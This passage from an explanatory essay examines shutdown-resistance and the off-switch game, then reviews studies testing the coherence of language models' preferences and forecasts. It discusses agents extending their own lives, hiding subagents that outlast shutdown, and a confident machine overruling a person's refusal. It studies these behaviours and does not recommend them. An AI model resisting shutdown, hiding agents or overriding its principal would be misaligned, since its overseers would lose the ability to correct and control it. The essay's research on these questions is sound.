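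An agent would gain the lost coins by extending its own life, and the design is meant to make such gains unattractive. The objection is strongest when people would want the agent to keep itself running, as with a rescue robot that has to return to its charger. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which Thorstad thinks the existing arguments don't settle.

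A neutral agent might also create other agents that carry on after it stops. Thornley replies that the agent would itself struggle to get them to do what it wanted. It would also give up nothing to hide them, since hiding them would only help it avoid early shutdown, so people would probably notice and could train against the behaviour.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose giving up Continuity as well as Completeness. If obeying a shutdown instruction adds only a fixed amount to an agent's utility, a valuable enough task will outweigh that amount. They would therefore give the instruction lexical priority, so that no amount of success at the task could compensate for disobeying.

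Like other violations of Continuity, this priority can require large sacrifices. If the agent applies it to probabilities, it will give up any amount of work to make a missed instruction even slightly less likely. A useful version would need to limit how far the agent goes to make sure it has heard correctly.

### Asking before acting

Another of Thorstad's reasons for doubting that capable agents will resist shutdown is that a request to stop carries information. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI agent that cared about people could likewise infer from an urgent request to stop that carrying on might be disastrous. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button does not include such a request.

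*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of this idea. A machine wants to maximize a person's utility but doesn't know what she prefers. It can carry out some action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. The action gives her an unknown utility U, and switching off gives her 0. If she is rational, she will approve the action when U is at least 0 and otherwise switch the machine off. Letting her decide is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the average by the machine's credences, and

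E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

This is Good's inequality for a question with two answers. The left side is strictly greater if the machine assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, a machine called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob treats every value from −40 to 60 as equally likely for her utility from the booking. The average is 10, so Rob would book if it couldn't ask. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, with an average utility of 30, so the average utility from asking is 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than from booking without asking, because there is a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a booking that would have lowered her utility by 20 on average.

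If Rob is more confident, it gains less from asking. Suppose the range is from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

### Why the machine might not ask

That half unit is easy to lose. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) examines the result's assumptions about the machine and about Alice. He assumes for the sake of argument that decision theory can describe AI agents, although nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximizing expected utility.

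A machine might give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Buchak's agents do, or it might have imprecise credences. Neth notes that developers could have good reasons to build such machines, because many people share these attitudes and may want an assistant to respect them. Both kinds of agent sometimes refuse free evidence. In the hotel example, however, either kind would still ask Alice, because asking can never turn out worse than booking or doing nothing as long as she always answers correctly.

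The problem arises when the answer may be wrong. The risk-averse grower chose not to read a free forecast that was right nine times in ten. If a machine with her attitude to risk faced the same payoffs when deciding whether to shut down a furnace, it would leave the furnace running without consulting an operator who was right just as often.

A machine may also doubt that it will conditionalize on what it hears. Neth points out that exact conditionalization is NP-hard for a common way of representing probabilities, so no known method is fast in every case. An advanced machine would also know that it is a physical system whose updating can go wrong. Any such doubt gives an agent reason to refuse free evidence in some decision, as Neth argued about people. This doesn't mean it will refuse in the decisions that matter for safety. If the machine simply carries out Alice's answer, it doesn't need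 to update correctly.

His most damaging objection leaves Good's assumptions in place and concerns Alice. She may lie or deceive herself, or Rob may mishear her. Suppose that Rob is confident, with the range from −10 to 90, and that with probability ε her answer is the opposite of the correct one. If Rob asks and obeys, the expected utility is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is above about 1.2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth less than 40, so Rob books without asking. Rob tolerates far more error when he is less confident. With the range from −40 to 60, asking and obeying is worth 18 − 26ε, which stays above 10 until ε is about 31 per cent. But for any error rate above zero, Neth can construct a case in which Rob is confident enough not to ask.

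Good's theorem still holds here, because obeying Alice is different from learning her answer. When Rob obeys, it gives up the option of booking after she says no. If it could hear her answer and then choose for itself, listening would never be worth less than 40, so Rob would have no reason to avoid her answer. But when ε is 2 per cent, it would ignore a no and book anyway, because it would think the chance that she was mistaken high enough to make booking worthwhile.

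One reply is that Rob is right to overrule Alice if she is probably mistaken. Neth agrees that this is rational by Rob's own credences, and that people could accept it if those credences were reasonable. But the game was meant to spare developers from having to specify human preferences correctly in advance. If Rob's willingness to defer depends on its initial credences about those preferences, developers have to get those credences right instead. A machine that was confident enough about what people want might carry out a plan against climate change that permanently turned the sky orange, without first asking whether they objected.

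Other studies of the game also find that deference depends on these details. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine will do for any beliefs and any degree of human irrationality, and finds that its choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues find this treatment artificial, since it models an irrational person as someone who minimizes her own utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the person instead makes occasional mistakes, and the machine learns what she wants from the preferences she reports. The paper shows that the machine will then leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about her utilities. If Rob's model estimated 40 with no uncertainty, even a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken refusal would lower the value of asking to 39.6. But uncertainty is not sufficient, since Neth's confident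 Rob is uncertain and still doesn't ask.

People can have preferential gaps too. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone forced to choose between two answers she can't compare may choose differently the next time. A machine that assumes her preferences are complete will treat the reversal as a mistake, and so has less reason to defer to her. They therefore want machines to allow for gaps in the human preferences they learn.

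Thornley's proposal does not depend on the machine trusting a person's judgement in this way. A POST-agent that thought a shutdown request was mistaken still would not give up anything to avoid an early shutdown. But it has no reason to ask whether it should stop unless the answer would help it do better over a given length of time, even when a person could tell it that carrying on would be a disaster.

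## Tests of coherence in language models

Researchers test whether a language model's answers fit expected utility theory by asking it to choose between outcomes or to give probabilities. They then look for cyclic preferences, which allow a money pump, and incoherent probabilities, which allow a Dutch book. Recent models rarely show such cycles, but they often give incoherent probabilities.

### Cycles and utility functions

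*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt gave a model two of these outcomes and asked which it preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and treated the share of answers favouring an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

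To look for cycles, the team picked three outcomes at random and calculated how likely a model's choices among them were to form one. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. The team also fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

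Mazeika and colleagues then compared the utility of a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This is only indirect evidence for Independence, because a model could have a small average difference and still make Allais's choices.

The evidence for Completeness is weaker. The team measured how consistently a model chose the same outcome, and took greater consistency as a sign of more complete preferences. But a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap like the graduate's, because she too would have to answer "A" or "B". To find the gap, an experimenter would have to add $100 to one post and see whether that settled her choice.

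The format can also affect the ranking itself. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries, with and without the option of a neutral answer. When a model had to take a side on a four-point scale, it favoured some countries over others. The paper concludes that such answers result largely from how researchers ask and do not reveal stable preferences.

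*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies a stricter test than looking for cycles. Suppose a model chooses X over Y 80 per cent of the time and Y over Z 70 per cent of the time. If it had a single ranking and its answers varied only through random noise, it would choose X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time. A figure of 60 per cent would not create a cycle, but a single ranking plus noise could not explain it. The paper reports significant violations of this condition in every model and dataset it examined, including the Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

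One explanation for cyclic choices is that a model has several rankings and uses different ones on different occasions. Suppose it picked at random among the rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol, the three board members. It would choose X over Y two-thirds of the time, and likewise Y over Z and Z over X, although each member's ranking is transitive. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes a test of whether any mixture of transitive rankings could produce a model's choices.

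A language model whose ranking of options changes could lose money even if its average preferences contained no cycle. It might pay a penny to swap X for Y under one ranking, then a penny to swap back under another. Gustafsson's money pumps assume that preferences stay the same, so they don't cover this loss, and a low rate of cycles does not rule it out.

### Choices between portfolios

In June 2026, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models, from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each model chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. It had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

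All twelve models consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. To test transitivity, Buchanan and Foster checked whether a model that ranked one portfolio above a second, and the second above a third, also ranked the first above the third. Four models always did. The paper's text gives the lowest score as 95.7 per cent, but its table lists 85.7 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

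These scores average over both orders of the options, which hides a strong effect of position. When both options were the same portfolio, most models nearly always picked the same letter. Buchanan and Foster point out that this costs nothing, because the portfolios are identical. But a dealer who controlled the order might be able to sell a model a slightly worse portfolio by listing it in the position the model favours. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the other two also changed how strongly a model preferred one of them to the other.

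Every model was averse to risk, which expected utility theory allows, and a curved utility function describes the aversion fairly well. The experiment does not show whether any model also gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as Buchak's agents do. To find out, an experimenter would need choices like Allais's, in which the probabilities vary and the prizes stay the same.

### From stated preferences to actions

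A model that ranks outcomes consistently may not act on the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility functions to choices about religions, animals, countries and policies made by seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The functions correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the models passed checks for transitivity. The paper still reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour.

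*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) addresses this problem by having 20 models from ten providers perform the tasks they choose. The models' preferences were similar. Among questions, for example, they preferred explaining concepts and troubleshooting. This agreement suggests the choices are not just noise, but models could agree and still have cycles or gaps in their preferences.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models endorse with the choices they make in particular situations. The correlation rose when models could give a neutral answer about their values, because this removed weak opinions. When they could also decline to choose in the situations, it fell to about zero or below, because they so often stayed neutral. Some of the preferences in forced-choice studies may therefore exist only because the model had to answer. But a neutral answer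 doesn't prove that the model has a preferential gap, since developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides.

A model may also represent which action is better and fail to take it. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) studied three models moving around a grid or shopping on a simulated website. The researchers could read the relative value of the available actions from the models' internal activity, but the models did not reliably act on it. Their behaviour improved when the researchers intervened on that activity. Such a model could pay for something it could have kept, even if the values it represented were coherent. The loss would show a failure to act on its preferences. Gustafsson excludes this possibility by considering only agents that are otherwise rational.

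### Scoring forecasts by a trader's profit

Researchers can treat a set of forecasts as betting prices and measure its incoherence as an amount of money. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores a model by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against it.

If the model accepted any number of bets at fixed prices, even a tiny inconsistency would allow unlimited profit. The score is therefore based on a market in which prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves the price of a question from q to p gains ln(p/q) dollars if the answer is yes and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it is no, where a negative amount is a loss.

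Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7, but gives it 0.4 when the question describes the same event in other words. The trader moves both prices to 0.555:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the first price from 0.7 | −23.21 cents | +39.43 cents |
| Raise the second price from 0.4 | +32.75 cents | −29.89 cents |
| Total | +9.54 cents | +9.54 cents |

No other price would guarantee him more. At 0.6, for example, he would gain about 25 cents if the event happened but lose about 12 cents if it didn't. For two forecasts a and b of the same event, the guaranteed profit is

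−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))),

which is zero only if a and b are equal.

The same formula works for an event and its opposite, with b replaced by one minus the forecast for the opposite. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give a profit of about 1 cent, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also sum to a number 0.1 away from 1, but give a profit of 5.7 cents because the score penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

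The team tested models from 2024 on ten logical relations, with 500 sets of questions for each relation. The questions came from prediction websites and news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the check on an event and its opposite in 58 per cent of the sets from prediction websites and 52 per cent of those from news. It failed almost as often when two questions described the same event in different words.

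More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately. But adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove one kind of inconsistency did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on other checks. A model that always answered 50 per cent would pass several checks with no information about the events.

Another difficulty is that a model may answer the same question differently each time. Paleka and colleagues use a threshold to allow for small variations, but a failure above it could still come from unstable answers rather than from stable but incoherent credences.

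In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns from the second half of 2025, collecting about 365,000 answers. In the basic test, a model saw 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities, each in a separate session, for 14 possible results the next day. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked, with prices fixed.

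In one example, a model gave probability 0.4000 to a return in the range just below zero, 0.3833 to one in the range just above zero, and 0.8167 to a return in either range. The two separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. A trader who bought a bet on each separate range and sold a bet on the combined range, each with a stake of a third of a dollar, would gain 1.1 cents whatever happened.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less. Rounding could explain at most 0.005 cents of profit, so even GPT-OSS-120B was not fully coherent. Questions about two stocks together or about several days exposed further inconsistencies.

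The wording of a question had a large effect on the guaranteed profit. Adding irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. Naming the company also increased it, as did telling the model to start by counting how often past returns fell in each range. Andrews and Sarkar accept that they measure the coherence of a model's responses, which may not correspond to anything it believes. The inconsistency still matters to someone who relies on the forecasts, but it is weaker evidence of the kind of fault in belief that Ramsey and Christensen had in mind.

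### Predictable changes of belief

A bookmaker can also exploit a model that violates Credal Reflection, meaning that its present credence differs from the average of its possible later ones. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates that the largest share of its wealth such a model can be certain to lose is D/(1 + D), where D is the distance between its present probabilities and the average of its later ones. For a yes-or-no question, D is the difference between the two probabilities. A model that gives 0.6 now and will give 0.5 on average later can be certain to lose at most 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, of its wealth.

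He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked for a related pattern in models' reasoning. A martingale is a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value, as Credal Reflection requires of credences. For each question, the team recorded the model's belief b before a stretch of reasoning and the change Δb afterwards. They then fitted a straight line to the results across many questions:

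Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If the score is 0.1, the change in a belief that starts at 0.9 will on average be 0.08 higher than the change in one that starts at 0.1, so strong opinions tend to become stronger. A score of zero means that the starting belief does not linearly predict the change.

The team tested six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions were about future events, value-laden disputes from an internet forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. When a model reasoned step by step on its own, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for the forum disputes. Telling models to think critically barely reduced the scores overall.

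He and colleagues had another model, usually GPT-4o, rate how strongly each piece of text supported a claim. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of other models and two people, but a model's writing can become more emphatic without its credence changing. The study also covered only a model's own reasoning, not its response to new outside evidence.

Another problem is that the regression averages over the questions the team asked, whereas Credal Reflection concerns an average weighted by the model's own credences. A model's first answers might be too cautious, so that events it rates at 70 per cent happen 90 per cent of the time. Good evidence would then usually raise those answers, and the model would have a positive score even if it conditionalized perfectly. But the team found that scores further from zero went with less accurate forecasts, which makes it harder to attribute the results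 to the correction of excessive caution.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem by testing how a model's predictions change as it adds its own outputs to its input, so the average is over the model's own predictions. The paper notes that a 2024 study by Fabian Falck and colleagues had already found violations of the martingale property in simple statistical experiments.

Other studies compare a model's updates directly with Bayes' theorem, the formula behind conditionalization. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested five families of models and found that larger models and those with higher benchmark scores updated more consistently with the theorem. However, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that approximately correct updating deteriorated over long interactions. A short test may therefore overestimate how well a model will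 update during a long task.

Reasoning and computer code can help language models update probabilities coherently. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on guessing an animal from yes-or-no answers and on classifying invented proteins from experimental results. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' theorem. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler protein problems and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. With access to code, they could also approximate answers too complex to calculate exactly.

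The protein problems specify the starting probabilities and how likely each result is, so this shows that the models can do the calculation when given the numbers. To forecast a political event, a model must produce those numbers itself. Filbry and colleagues include a separate Dutch-book test for such forecasts, asking related questions in separate chats and in a single chat. The comparison matters because a model that sees the questions together can make its answers agree.

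### Evidence a model could refuse

A limited search found no experiment that offers a model free evidence and lets it decline. The closest studies test whether models seek information when it would help. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test in which an agent must plan for someone who knows facts missing from the records. A program calculates how much each missing fact could change the best plan, so researchers can tell whether the agent asked about the facts that mattered. The test also includes facts that leave the plan unchanged, which a good agent should not ask about.

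Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give models a rule for deciding when to ask the user a question. A model estimates how much an answer would improve its decision and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. But the researchers supplied the rule, so the result doesn't show what models do without it. Declining to ask can also be sensible here, because the information isn't free when asking bothers the user.

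To test for the patient's behaviour, an experimenter would have to offer a model a free sealed result and see whether the model would pay to leave it unopened. Even a refusal would be hard to interpret, because the model might give extra weight to the worst outcomes or reasonably doubt that it would use the result well.

The same search found no study that offers a model a series of trades like the dean's. Such a study would need more than one kind of pump. A model that treated each offer as the last could lose $60 in the dean's original three trades, but it would refuse to pay $20 at the start of the 2020 pump because it would not foresee the later offers. A model that refused to pay could therefore still have cyclic preferences.
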